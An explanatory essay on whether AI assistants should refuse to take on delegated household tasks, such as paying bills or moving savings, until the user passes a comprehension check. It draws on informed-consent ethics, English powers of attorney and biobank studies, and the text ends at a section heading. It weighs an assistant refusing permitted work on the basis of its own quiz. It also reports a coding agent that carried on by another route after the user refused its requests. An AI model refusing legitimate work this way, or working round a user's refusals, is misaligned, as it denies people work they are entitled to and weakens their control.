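# Should AI assistants refuse delegation until people pass a comprehension check?

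## What a comprehension check before delegation is

A mandatory comprehension check is a test of understanding that a person must pass before someone else accepts their consent, or before a delegation takes effect. The idea comes from research ethics, where people argue about whether a volunteer who fails such a test may still join a study. With AI assistants, a householder might tell an assistant to pay the household's bills, switch suppliers when a better deal turns up, and move spare savings to wherever they earn most. The assistant could start at once, but it declines until the householder has answered five questions correctly.

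1. Which payments can the assistant make without asking, and up to what sum?
2. If it signs a new electricity or phone contract, whom does the contract bind, and for how long?
3. Can the savings it moves lose value, or end up locked away for a fixed term?
4. Who bears the loss if it makes a mistake, or if a fraudulent email tricks it into paying?
5. How can the householder stop it, and which of its actions will stand even then?

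Suppose the householder gets three right. The assistant takes over nothing, and the bills stay on the kitchen table.

### Principal, delegation, consent and capacity

The householder is the principal, the person who gives the assistant its authority and on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from the law of agency. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* quotes a 1958 American statement of that law, under which agency begins when one person consents that another "shall act on his behalf and subject to his control" and the other agrees.

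Delegation means giving an assistant authority to decide or act without asking each time. For example, an assistant with standing permission to make bank transfers has delegated authority, but one that drafts a transfer and waits for the user's approval does not. Mateescu's *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* takes the concept from the study of organisations, where principals delegate because they lack the time or expertise to manage everything themselves, and lose some control in exchange. People hand over their savings partly to avoid learning how to manage them, so a comprehension check that required them to know what the assistant knows would defeat the purpose. The five questions above cover only the terms of the delegation.

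Informed consent is voluntary permission from someone who is able to decide, has been told what the permission covers, and understands it to some degree. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on the ethics of social robots, traces the practice to research and medicine, where most people cannot follow the matter without an explanation. It argues that having the information is not enough and that the person has to take it in. Theories of valid consent disagree about how much the person must understand. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, recommends telling patients in plain language that a computer has analysed their data and that they may ask for a human review. A clinic could tell every patient this without learning whether any of them had understood, which is what a comprehension check is meant to find out.

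A comprehension check differs from an assessment of decision-making capacity, which in law and medicine is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A householder who scores three out of five may have full capacity but have skimmed the terms. A fail shows that the person did not give the right answers on that occasion, and an assistant would be making a serious mistake if it treated that as proof of incapacity.

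### Why the question arises for a well-behaved assistant

An intent-aligned AI is one that tries to do what its principal wants. Such an assistant can work correctly and still accept authority from someone who doesn't understand what they are handing over. If the householder wants it to take over the savings, it does so, whether or not the householder knows that the best interest rate comes with a three-year lock-in.

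*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies the ways delegation to AI agents fails. One category, boundary violation, is for agents that go beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Read strictly, that definition covers an assistant that stays within its formal permissions if the user misread them.

A decent reply to all this is that people generally do not want to be surprised by their bank balance, so an assistant trying to do what its principal wants would probably notice the lock-in and mention it. That would be enough in many cases. But the householder may answer "fine, just do it". The assistant then has a clear instruction and good grounds for thinking that the person has not understood it. Trying to do what the principal wants seems to favour going ahead, so refusing needs some further justification.

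One possible reason to check comprehension before delegation is that checking afterwards may be too late. In *Agentic Literacy Debt*, Nama (2026) argues that existing ideas of AI literacy assume a user who reads and judges an output before anything happens, whereas an agent can transfer money or delete records before the user has seen anything. The paper is conceptual and has no data of its own, but the point about timing holds for a signed contract or a payment to a fraudster.

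Another concerns millions of households at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the process it is named after, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers of decisions to AI, without a sudden takeover by machines. They argue that societies serve human interests tolerably well because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because economies and states cannot run without human labour and thought. Both reasons weaken as AI replaces people in these roles. This can happen even while every AI system follows the goals specified for it, so they hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. A household that lets an assistant pick its bank, insurer and electricity supplier has given away a little of the consumer choice on which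 their argument relies.

This argument is based on mechanisms, and the paper that makes it calls for metrics that could detect the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, includes that paper's account among those that assume uninterrupted technological progress.

### The working parts of a check

The designer of a check has to decide what triggers it, what questions it includes, what the pass mark is, how retakes work and what happens when someone fails.

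In the running example, a request for standing authority over money triggers the check. A designer could instead base the trigger on a sum of money or a type of act, such as signing a contract. If the trigger is too sensitive, the householder has to take the check even to delegate a small payment like the window cleaner's bill. If it is too coarse, a householder who hands over bills one at a time over several weeks never has to take the check, though the assistant ends up with the same powers. Nama describes this kind of build-up, in which permissions carry over from session to session and people rarely revoke them.

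A comprehension check must ask questions that have right answers, unlike an ordinary set-up screen. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants answered eight questions before they began, such as whether an assistant should pay a necessary fee of under $40 on its own. They chose between "do it automatically", "ask me first" and "never", and were told on the page that no answer was right or wrong. These questions record preferences, and someone could answer all eight without any idea what the assistant will do with the answers.

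The householder in the example must score five out of five to pass, but may retake the check immediately and as often as they like. A stricter design might require a day's wait between attempts, or new questions each time.

The assistant refuses the whole handover, including the bills, until the person passes the check. Failing a comprehension check is an unusual ground for refusal. *DelegationBench* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should ask before acting, gives models four options: act, ask for authorisation, request missing information, or refuse. Models should refuse only when an action is harmful, prohibited or fundamentally inappropriate, not merely because permission or information is missing. The test is whether the user's instruction authorises the action. The benchmark has no separate label for a clear instruction from someone who does not understand it.

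### Who sets the check

An assistant can set the check itself, writing questions for a particular person when it judges during a conversation that they don't seem to know what they are giving away. Alternatively, the provider, the company that runs the assistant, can ask every new customer the same five questions. A legislature can also require all providers to do this.

The householder's options depend on who imposes the check. If the assistant made up its own test, they may be able to argue with it. If the test is part of a provider's set-up screen, they cannot argue, but they can switch to a competitor that has no quiz, and every provider knows this. If the law requires the test, they cannot avoid it by switching to another provider that obeys the law. More generally, Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* says that where an agent pauses for approval and where it carries on unsupervised is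 a design choice, and that it matters whether the developer, the deploying company or the user makes it. The provider may also be more than one company. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the law of agency expects one principal and one agent, while trainers, hosts, developers and tool providers all shape how an AI agent behaves.

Lawmakers have so far pursued other measures. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, summarises an American proposal under which consumer agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before representing a user, protect the user's data and keep real-time records of their actions. Those duties fall on the agent and its provider, whereas a statutory comprehension check would require the user to pass a test before delegating.

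### What people want to hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey ran between April and July 2026. The researchers wrote 45 short task descriptions, five for each of nine areas of life, and each participant rated one randomly drawn task per area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it.

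Across all tasks, 15.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none". For travel, 21.1% wanted to hand over everything and 10.4% nothing, while for mental health and emotional support, 10.0% wanted to hand over everything and 31.8% nothing. Personal finance had the third-highest share of answers for complete automation (17.0%) and the second-highest for none (18.7%), so a household assistant that handles finances would have many users at each extreme.

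People who trusted the AI agent more were more willing to delegate to it. On five-point scales, one extra point of trust was associated with about half a point more desired automation, after adjustment for other factors. How much people said they knew about AI made no significant difference. This is consistent with the worry behind a comprehension check, that people delegate based on confidence rather than knowledge. However, the survey did not test what people knew, and it had few novices for comparison because 88.2% of the sample called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable.

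The evidence is weaker on whether people want to keep the decision themselves. Wheeler and colleagues asked everyone who wanted some automation how the AI should do the task, and interpreted the answers as a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps oversight or the final say. One participant wanted an AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or a final say, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task itself. Many people may have assumed they would have a veto, since the question did not ask about it.

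All the tasks were hypothetical. Of the five finance tasks, the closest to the running example was managing subscriptions, including cancellations and renewals; none was paying a bill or moving savings. Each task drew fewer than 60 ratings on average.

### Whether anyone has proposed or tested one

As of October 2026, apparently nobody has proposed or tested a comprehension check that people must pass before delegating, at least for general-purpose assistants. Searches of preprints and the web found no examples, although they could have missed a product announcement or a news story.

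The best evidence that current systems lack comprehension checks comes from *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026). The paper reviews 21 systems, published between 2024 and 2026, that let individual users decide what an agent may do. It sorts them by how users state their permissions, how the system turns these into rules, and how it enforces the rules. No category covers testing whether the user understands. Most of the systems try to ask less of users: twelve of the 21 reduce what users must specify, and five of those twelve predict the permissions from context instead of having the user choose them explicitly.

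Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Four of them relied at least some of the time on frequent requests for approval, which is hard to reconcile with Nama's claim that the user typically gets a single "Allow" button. But a person can repeatedly approve such requests without reading them, so approval doesn't show that they understood what they allowed. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests replacing the yes/no prompt with authentication for highly sensitive decisions. That would confirm the identity of the person consenting without testing their understanding.

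The closest parallel is in software. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends testing the people who review an AI agent's work, separately for each level of autonomy the agent might get. Before they see the answer, reviewers should predict which resources an action will affect, say how to undo it and find the evidence behind the agent's claims. Under a companion rule, they explain a change back before it enters the shared code. These reviewers are professionals checking work in their own field, unlike a householder with a savings account. Tesla's quiz for drivers who use its driving software does test ordinary consumers, but only on one narrow system.

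*The AI Driver's Licence* goes much further, proposing that everyone who uses advanced AI should need a licence, granted after minimal technical and ethical training. An international body would set the standard and governments would enforce it. The proposal is mainly aimed at misuse. The householder who signs away the savings without understanding the terms isn't misusing the AI, and could hold such a licence and still score three out of five on the comprehension check.

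## What the person would have to understand

The five questions in the household's check are sensible, but a designer could just as well ask how often the assistant makes mistakes or who else sees the bank statements. To choose, the designer has to decide what people must understand before their permission counts. Research ethicists have long argued about this for clinical trials, and their theories lead to different tests.

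### The standard view

Most scholars who have analysed informed consent hold that volunteers must understand everything that researchers have to tell them. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, call this the standard view. It gives the same content to the disclosure requirement (what the party asking for consent must tell the other for the consent to be valid) and the understanding requirement (what the person consenting must grasp). Consent is therefore invalid if a volunteer doesn't understand something that the researcher had to disclose.

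The main codes of research ethics all contain some version of a comprehension requirement. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, a response to Nazi experiments, requires "sufficient knowledge and comprehension of the elements of the subject matter involved" and lists the experiment's nature, duration, purpose, methods, hazards and effects on health. The American Belmont Report (1978) makes investigators responsible for finding out whether the subject has understood the information. The 2016 guidelines of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) list 26 items to disclose, plus nine for particular contexts, and whoever obtains consent must ensure that the volunteer has adequately understood them. Under both the 2013 and 2024 versions of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, a doctor seeks consent only after ensuring that the volunteer has understood the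 information.

The word "adequately" allows for some gaps in understanding. As Millum and Bromwich point out, no volunteer could state the exact size and probability of every possible harm, so a rough grasp of the most common and most serious ones might be enough. Even so, a household check on this model would be long, because it would cover the assistant's powers, the terms of the contracts it may sign, the risks to the savings, any commission the provider earns, and how to withdraw.

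Real volunteers fall well short of the standard. Millum and Bromwich cite a 2001 study of American cancer patients who had joined trials, in which 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had been proven the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. In the same study, 64% failed to recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment. If the standard view is right, many of these patients never gave valid consent, and researchers should have halted further trials until they could exclude everyone who misunderstood. Researchers mostly carried on. Some experts on a biobank panel became less sure of their own list of essential facts when they saw how many people failed it.

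### Interests and inducements

Supporters of the standard view think disclosure would be pointless if nobody understood it. But they disagree about why understanding matters, and so about which facts a person would have to understand.

On the interests view, which Millum and Bromwich attribute to David Wendler and Christine Grady, a person must understand every truth about the research that bears on their interests. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp defended a version of the inducements view, on which a person must understand every truth they would consider relevant to the decision.

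A drug's serious side effects usually appear on both lists. In household decisions, the lists are more likely to differ. Someone who will need their savings for a new boiler next winter has an interest in knowing about a three-year lock-in, even if they dismiss it. A person who refuses to bank with a firm that lends to coal mines would want to know where their money goes, though it makes no difference to their finances.

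Faden and Beauchamp also allow that the understanding may come from somewhere other than the person asking for consent. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, gives the example of a patient who is a medical expert. Similarly, a retired banker could pass a test about savings without reading the assistant's explanation.

### An aspiration or a minimum standard

Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, argues that the standard view confuses an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard. Researchers should explain a trial in the hope that volunteers will understand it, but a volunteer who misunderstands can still give valid consent. He also objects that the standard view makes researchers wholly responsible for comprehension and would shut down many studies that are otherwise ethical.

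The worry about shutting down studies comes from the therapeutic misconception, in which patients join a trial believing that its aim is to treat them. *Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich, 2014) reconstructs Sreenivasan's argument. One good reason to require understanding is that it lets volunteers protect their interests. But if an independent committee has approved a trial, the drug has passed the first phase of testing, and the benefits to participants alone outweigh the risks, then joining is in the patients' clinical interests whatever they believe about it. Sreenivasan therefore concludes that a competent adult who has received the relevant information and agrees freely has given valid consent.

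Bromwich replies that no trial fits the description. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments usually adds blood draws, scans or lumbar punctures, which help the research and carry some risk for the patient. A few studies, such as those that only record the results of ordinary care, add no such procedures. But patients in those studies who think the aim is to treat them are correct, so they have no misconception to excuse. This is a good objection to Sreenivasan's claim about trials, but it doesn't affect his distinction between an aspiration and a requirement, which Bromwich considers the valuable part of his argument.

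The argument is even weaker for the household, because no independent committee has checked that the handover is good for the householder. If the provider earns a commission whenever the assistant switches suppliers, some switches may benefit the provider at the household's expense, much as the extra lumbar puncture benefits the research. Paying the existing electricity bill on time is closer to Sreenivasan's favourable trial than moving the savings is.

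Sreenivasan also suggests that, where an independent judgment finds a trial favourable, an ignorant "yes" should be treated the same as an ignorant "no". Bromwich disagrees because someone who ignorantly refuses a procedure may miss a benefit but has not been wronged, whereas consent gives other people access to their body or property. Similarly, a confused householder who turns the assistant down keeps paying the bills by hand, but one who accepts may lose the use of the savings.

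His point about the burden of ensuring understanding is weaker for software, though. A researcher who must get every volunteer to understand may never fill the trial. An assistant can explain a lock-in ten times, and the main drawback is that the householder may lose patience.

### Two trials in which the volunteers understand the same things

Millum and Bromwich go further than Sreenivasan by arguing that disclosure and understanding serve different purposes. One half of their argument is that people must sometimes understand things that nobody has to disclose. For example, a volunteer must understand that signing the form gives consent, but a researcher needn't tell him so because she can safely assume that he knows.

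For the other half they compare two trials of a drug that has four risks, A, B, C and D.

- In the first trial, the researcher knows only about A and B, and nobody else knows about C or D either. She tells the volunteer about A and B and adds that there may be unknown risks. He understands all this and agrees.
- In the second trial, the researcher also knows about C but doesn't mention it. She tells the volunteer exactly what the first volunteer heard. He understands it and agrees.

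Only the first consent seems valid. Yet both volunteers understand the same things and are equally able to protect their interests and act on what matters to them. So neither the interests view nor the inducements view can explain why only the second consent is invalid.

Millum and Bromwich's explanation is that by withholding risk C, the researcher controls what the volunteer gets to consider and therefore his decision, even if she only wanted to spare him worry. To avoid this, she must disclose any fact that she knows, has reason to think is relevant to his decision, and judges he would reasonably expect to hear. She must also use words he can understand, because explaining the risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish controls his decision as much as not disclosing them would.

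A defender of the standard view could answer that the second volunteer fails to understand something the researcher should have told him. Millum and Bromwich reply that this abandons the original reason for requiring understanding. If understanding matters because it protects his interests, he needs the facts that affect them, and these will seldom match what one researcher happens to know. Requiring him to understand everything he could find out doesn't help either. An acquaintance of his might have read an unpublished study that reveals risk C, but this would not plausibly invalidate his consent when the researcher has never heard of the study.

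The two cases show that people can consent without understanding every risk. They don't by themselves show that people can consent while misunderstanding a risk the researcher knows about and has explained, which is the situation of most people who fail a comprehension check.

The same pair of cases could arise in a household. In one home, the assistant moves the savings to a bank that later freezes withdrawals, which no one expected. In another, the assistant knows about a three-year lock-in but leaves it out of its explanation. Both householders could score full marks on a test of what the assistant told them. Such a check measures only the householder, so it can't catch a misleading explanation from whoever wrote the questions.

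### Three things a person must understand

If disclosure exists to prevent control, we need another basis for deciding how much a person must understand. Millum and Bromwich look for one in what consenting involves. Suppose a doctor asks to draw a patient's blood, but the patient mishears her and thinks she is asking about the traffic. If he says "yes", he hasn't consented to the blood draw or to anything else. From cases like this, they conclude that a person must understand three things: that they are giving consent, how to exercise the right to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to.

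The last of these requires only a modest description. Someone can lend a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower needs it, and a volunteer can agree to take an experimental drug whose risks nobody knows yet. Millum and Bromwich conclude that consent doesn't require understanding purposes or risks. People do need to understand how their consent changes what the other party may do. A patient who agrees to a blood test permits a nurse to put a thin needle in their arm and take a little blood, but not two pints. Dougherty quotes a similar minimum from Sreenivasan, which is that people understand what it means to consent and a basic description of what will happen.

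These three things are less trivial than they sound for someone delegating to an assistant. Most people know that signing a hospital form gives consent, but they may not know whether typing "sort out my savings" asks for advice or hands over control. Millum and Bromwich say that where signing is not a familiar way to consent, the researcher would have to explain it, and the same reasoning applies to an instruction typed into a chat window. The householder must also know that they can refuse all or part of the delegation, for example by letting the assistant handle the bills but not the savings. If the permission is a standing one, it seems natural to add that they must know how to withdraw it.

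Delegation makes the biggest difference to the last item, what the person is consenting to. A patient's consent lifts the doctor's duty not to touch them. A householder who lets an assistant sign contracts also gives it the power to create new duties for the household, such as 24 monthly payments to a phone company. If consenting requires people to understand how their rights and duties change, the householder has to understand this power too. So someone who appoints an agent has to understand rather more than a patient does, even on an account that requires little of patients.

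Millum and Bromwich accept that valid consent isn't always enough to justify enrolling someone in a trial. They describe Billy, who is joining an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window, barely skims the form and asks nothing. He may understand that surgeons will open his skull and put something inside, which could make his consent valid, but it still seems wrong to enrol him. They explain this by a separate duty to help people make good decisions, which is less strict than the duty to obtain valid consent and grows with what the person has at stake. They say researchers should sometimes test understanding in cases like Billy's.

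On that view, an assistant has more reason to test a householder before handling their life savings than before handling their water bill. But the test then serves to keep the householder from using their permission badly, rather than to check that the permission is valid, which it may already be.

### Objections to such a thin requirement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a problem for theories that use consent mainly to prevent abuses such as fraud. If a doctor gives an excellent explanation but notices that the patient still misunderstands a crucial risk, then intuitively the doctor should make some effort to explain again, even though nobody has deceived anyone. Millum and Bromwich can appeal to the duty of care that they invoke for Billy. That answer seems adequate, and fulfilling the duty takes an assistant little effort.

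Dougherty raises a deeper disagreement over whether misunderstanding a risk can invalidate consent, and argues that it can if the person consents because they are not in a good enough position to decide. This may happen even when the other party has given all the help it could. Suppose a householder gives permission while wrongly believing that the savings can't fall in value, and would have refused on learning the truth. On Dougherty's account, that permission is probably invalid. If the householder would have gone ahead anyway, the mistake doesn't invalidate the permission in this way.

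This fits ordinary judgments better than a rule under which risks never matter, but it is hard to apply in a test. The examiner would need to know what the householder would have done with better information, and a score out of five doesn't show that.

### Whether delegation needs less understanding

People delegate to be spared the details, so delegation might require less understanding than other kinds of consent. Dougherty observes that it seems possible to consent to a surprise without knowing even roughly what it will be. Telling an assistant to do whatever is best with your savings looks similar.

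But someone who agrees to a surprise birthday outing still has a fair idea of the limits, even though she doesn't know what her friends have planned. They may drive her to a restaurant but not shave her head. A householder can likewise let the assistant choose an account, but needs to know whether it might buy shares or use an account that blocks withdrawals for three years. One permission may cover hundreds of later transactions, so a mistake about its limits can do more damage than a mistake about a single blood test. Delegation therefore seems to require less knowledge of particular acts than ordinary consent does, but more knowledge of limits.

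A useful comparison is with patients who tell their doctor that they would rather not hear the risks and that the doctor should choose. On Millum and Bromwich's account of disclosure, the doctor's silence then no longer controls the patient, because the patient has stopped expecting to hear the risks. The waiver is probably also valid on the inducements view, since these patients have said that the details won't affect their decision. But the risks bear on a patient's interests whether or not the patient wants to hear about them, so a strict reading of the interests view would make every such waiver invalid. That is hard to accept as a rule for competent adults, and it counts against the interests view as a test of validity.

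Choosing not to hear about a risk is different from mistakenly believing there is none. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (Bromwich and Millum, 2018) describes Miguel, who joins an early cancer vaccine trial after his doctor has talked him through the most important points. A week later she asks whether the risks worry him. "I'm sure this is safe—you're a doctor, after all!" he answers. Miguel thinks there are no risks, so he hasn't waived information about them. A householder who says "I know the savings could shrink, and I don't want the details" has waived information, while one who says "it's a computer, it won't lose my money" has made Miguel's mistake. A check could tell the two apart with a single question, and there would be no reason to test the first householder on the details.

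### The English lasting power of attorney

English law already requires a check on understanding for one kind of delegation between people. A lasting power of attorney is a document in which a person (the donor) appoints one or more attorneys to help make decisions on their behalf, for example about property and money (Hayes, *LPAs and the duties of a certificate provider*). Schedule 1 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, quoted in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *LPAs*, requires the document to include a certificate. In it, a certificate provider states their opinion that the donor understands the document's purpose and how much authority it gives the attorneys, that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure, and that nothing else would prevent the power from being created.

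The certificate provider doesn't have to be an expert. According to Birketts' *What is a Certificate Provider?*, a doctor, social worker or solicitor can do it, and so can a friend or neighbour who has known the donor personally for at least two years.

In *TA v The Public Guardian* (2023), a power of attorney was challenged on the ground that the certificate provider had not made the necessary checks of the donor's understanding. Mrs Justice Lieven held that certificate providers have to give an opinion, not just witness a signature, and so must take some steps to satisfy themselves that the donor understands (quoted in Wyard, 2024, *Court of Protection Property and Affairs Update*). Nelsons' *Importance Of The Duties Of The Certificate Provider* quotes her example of a certificate provider who had not spoken to the donor and so had no valid opinion to give.

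An earlier case, *The Public Guardian v RI* (2022), concerned a man with a learning disability and a diagnosis of chronic schizophrenia. According to Landmark Chambers' *Approach to assessing Lasting Power of Attorney capacity clarified*, a legal executive advised the man's mother that he should have a lasting power of attorney, then acted as certificate provider. The document appointed his mother and two brothers as attorneys. Elliot, who acted for the Public Guardian, concludes in *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified* that certificate providers should record how they fitted the assessment to the donor's impairment. The dispute was about decision-making capacity, which a household quiz doesn't measure, but the advice about fitting the questions to the person applies to a quiz too.

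The statute requires donors to understand the purpose of a power of attorney and the scope of the authority it gives. They don't have to predict which investments an attorney will choose, which supports the idea that delegation is mostly about limits. The law sets no pass mark and relies on the opinion of a separate person, the certificate provider, who can rephrase a question that confuses the donor. In the household example, by contrast, the assistant that would receive the authority also runs the test.

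A lasting power of attorney can continue after the donor has lost the capacity to supervise the attorney, whereas the householder can normally switch the assistant off. That is a reason to require less understanding from the householder. But the assistant may sign a contract minutes after getting permission, before the householder has a chance to reconsider.

### Five questions from each theory

The table gives five questions that a check might contain under each theory. The standard view would require more than five, so its column lists only some of them. The inducements column is written for a hypothetical householder who wants to save time, dislikes a particular bank and cares about privacy.

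| | Standard view | Interests view | Inducements view | Millum and Bromwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What may the assistant pay, sign and move? | Can the savings fall in value? | How much time will the householder still spend on bills? | Does this instruction give standing authority, or only ask for advice? |
| 2 | What are the most common and most serious ways to lose money? | Could the money be out of reach when the household needs it? | Could the savings end up at the bank the householder dislikes? | How can the householder refuse, or allow only the bills? |
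| 3 | How long can a new contract last? | Who bears the loss if a fraudster tricks the assistant? | Who else will see the bank statements? | Which payments can the assistant make without asking, and up to what sum? |
| 4 | Does the provider earn a commission when the assistant switches suppliers? | Could a late payment lead to a charge? | Could the assistant cancel a subscription that the householder wants to keep? | Can it sign contracts that the householder must then honour? |
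| 5 | How can the householder withdraw, and what will still stand? | Could a switch of supplier cost the household a discount? | Will the assistant interrupt the householder at work? | Can it put savings where the householder can't withdraw them? |

Suppose the two wrong answers in the original check were about whether savings can lose value and who bears the loss from a fraudulent email. The permission is invalid on the standard view. It is also invalid on the interests view, because both facts affect the household's finances. On the inducements view, its validity depends on whether this householder would have cared about those facts, so a provider couldn't set the same test for every customer, although an assistant that knows the household might write a suitable one. Under the list in the last column, the permission can stand if the assistant explained both points properly.

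The original question about savings also mixes a risk, the fall in value, with a lock-in, which is part of what householders are permitting because it changes what they may do with their own money. The fraud question could concern either a risk or what householders are permitting. If the terms make householders give up a claim to compensation, agreeing to them changes their rights, and they need to know that as well.

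The last column is the most defensible of the four as a test of whether a permission counts at all, because it covers what the householder is handing over without demanding financial expertise. Its weak point is the case of Dougherty's householder, who agreed only because of a false belief about risk. A question or two from the interests column would help in such cases when the savings are large, and the duty of care gives a reason to ask them.

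### What experienced users grasp about agents

Even the shortest of these lists may be hard for people who use agents every day. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. All of them used AI agents, mostly to write and change code.

In the survey, 73.0% of respondents believed they fully understood how their agents behave, 24.3% claimed partial understanding and 0.9% claimed none. The researchers warn that such self-ratings usually run high. In the interviews, almost half of participants described partial or no understanding. People mostly understood what they could see, such as changed files and logs. They were less sure how an agent decides what to do, when it asks for permission and how it uses their data. In the survey, 62.6% expressed doubt about whether agents do what they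 claim to be doing.

A householder may not need to know most of this, any more than a patient needs to know how a laboratory analyses blood. The findings about permissions are more worrying, because they concern what people are handing over. Of the 107 who answered those questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it also changed others. The agent had stayed within its permissions, but the interviewee had expected it to change only the project in the request. A householder who links a bank account so that the assistant can pay the gas bill could likewise wrongly assume that it can't touch the savings.

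These volunteers came partly from the researchers' own contacts and from online communities, and they were talking about code. Householders might be more careful with their own money, or know even less about what an agent can reach. Of the practitioners, 58.9% said they would never let an agent see their email or other personal information, access that a household assistant would probably need.

Refusing can be confusing too. One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach stayed within the limits the refusals were meant to set. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

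## Where to set the pass mark

The household's check requires five right answers out of five. That pass mark seems to follow if every question covers something a person must understand. American researchers applied the same reasoning to biobanks, which store people's blood and health information for future research.

### What the experts agreed on

Beskow, Dombeck and colleagues (2015), in *Informed consent for biobanking*, asked what a donor must understand for consent to be valid. They recruited 51 experts, including genome scientists, biobank managers, ethicists and community representatives, and surveyed them online three times in 2013. They used a Delphi process, so in each new round the panelists saw the results of the last one.

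The surveys used a model consent form with 16 sections. For each section, panelists had to identify the least a donor would need to say when explaining it in his own words. The researchers told panelists from the start that a coordinator would go over the section again with any donor who left something out, and that a donor who still couldn't give the minimum answer could not take part.

The panel's first answers contained 238 separate pieces of information. By the third round, the researchers had reduced these to a short statement for each section, and 47 panelists rated whether each statement amounted to adequate understanding. The researchers had decided beforehand to count 70% agreement as consensus, and the panel reached it on 15 of the 16 sections.

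For example, 96% agreed that donors need only know not to expect any benefits. Fewer, 87%, wanted donors to know that they can withdraw but can't get back samples from studies already under way. Agreement only just reached 70% on the proposed minimum for risks, which was knowing that someone could get access to information about the donor. Seventy-seven percent thought donors needn't understand anything about a certificate that limits when the biobank must hand over personal information. The only section without consensus concerned an American law against genetic discrimination.

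Panelists who disagreed with a statement mostly thought it required too little. All 12 who objected to "You are going to draw blood from me" wanted donors to know more than that. But one panelist worried that going through a form clause by clause produces too long a list.

### How many people missed the mark

Beskow, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Improving biobank consent comprehension*, tested a national sample of American adults online with a quiz based on the panel's list. Within each of four education levels, they randomly assigned participants to read either a traditional consent form or a simplified one. Whenever participants got an answer wrong, they reread the relevant part of the form and answered another question on the same topic.

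Even with this second chance, about a third of the sample, weighted to represent English-speaking adults in the United States, fell short of 100%. The second chance did raise scores for both forms and at every level of education. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the simplified form didn't significantly help the least educated group.

People probably did much worse on their first attempt. *Incorporating Biobank Consent into a Healthcare Setting* (Kasperbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 20% of people surveyed answered all 21 questions correctly, and that the average score was 83%. The paper doesn't mention the second chance, so these appear to be first-attempt scores.

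People with higher scores were also more willing to join a biobank, so some of those who failed would never have volunteered. A pass mark of 100% might therefore turn away fewer than a third of actual volunteers.

But real volunteers may also know less than people who take an online survey in peace. Kasperbauer and colleagues tested patients who had just joined a biobank while waiting for a doctor or a blood test. They used 11 questions from the same quiz, on topics the expert panel still considered essential after seeing the survey results. The 114 patients in the first phase got 53% right on average and answered "I don't know" to another 22%. Nobody had a perfect score. When the researchers added a bulleted summary of the main points to the form, 144 new patients also averaged 53%.

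Most of these patients took the test several days after joining, so it partly measured memory. About half of those invited never completed it. A check at the moment of delegation would avoid the memory problem but not distraction, since people often set up a payment while doing something else.

### The panel changes its mind

Beskow and Weinfurt (2019), in *Exploring understanding of “understanding”*, went back to the panel with the survey results. For each question, they showed what share of people had failed even on the second try and asked what should happen to those people. Panelists could recommend letting them enrol, turning them away, sending them back for further review or something else.

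For some topics the panel had called essential, more than 30% of panelists now said people could enrol without understanding them, which broke the 70% consensus. Many panelists chose further review. One later told Beskow and Weinfurt that "we all kinda backed down," and they suspect that some panelists chose review to put off the decision.

The panelists had always known that people who failed would be excluded, but they had not known how many would fail. One admitted assuming that ordinary people would understand the items on the list. Another said that seeing a large share of people get an item wrong made them ask whether they would really exclude someone for not knowing that fact.

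A high failure rate seems a doubtful reason for shortening a list of requirements. If donors must know a fact for their consent to be valid, it doesn't become optional because a third of the public doesn't know it. A few interviewees argued this, and thought the survey useful only for finding out where people needed better explanations. But a high failure rate can also mean that experts misjudged what people need to know to decide, or that a question is badly written. The percentages alone don't show which of these happened.

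Beskow and Weinfurt recommend that research teams find out how many people would meet various thresholds before choosing one. This could go wrong for a household assistant, because the provider loses customers with every fail. If 40% of people in a pilot missed the question about fraud losses, the provider would be tempted to drop that question. It would be safer to decide first which facts are essential, and then use the pilot only to reword the questions and revise the explanations that come before them.

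Regulators offer designers little help in setting a pass mark. American guidance on electronic consent suggests that researchers could use comprehension questions to gauge understanding. *Health care users’ acceptance of broad consent for storage of biological materials* (2022) found no guidelines in Uganda on assessing comprehension or on what to do when someone fails to understand.

### Why half the experts would enrol people who fail

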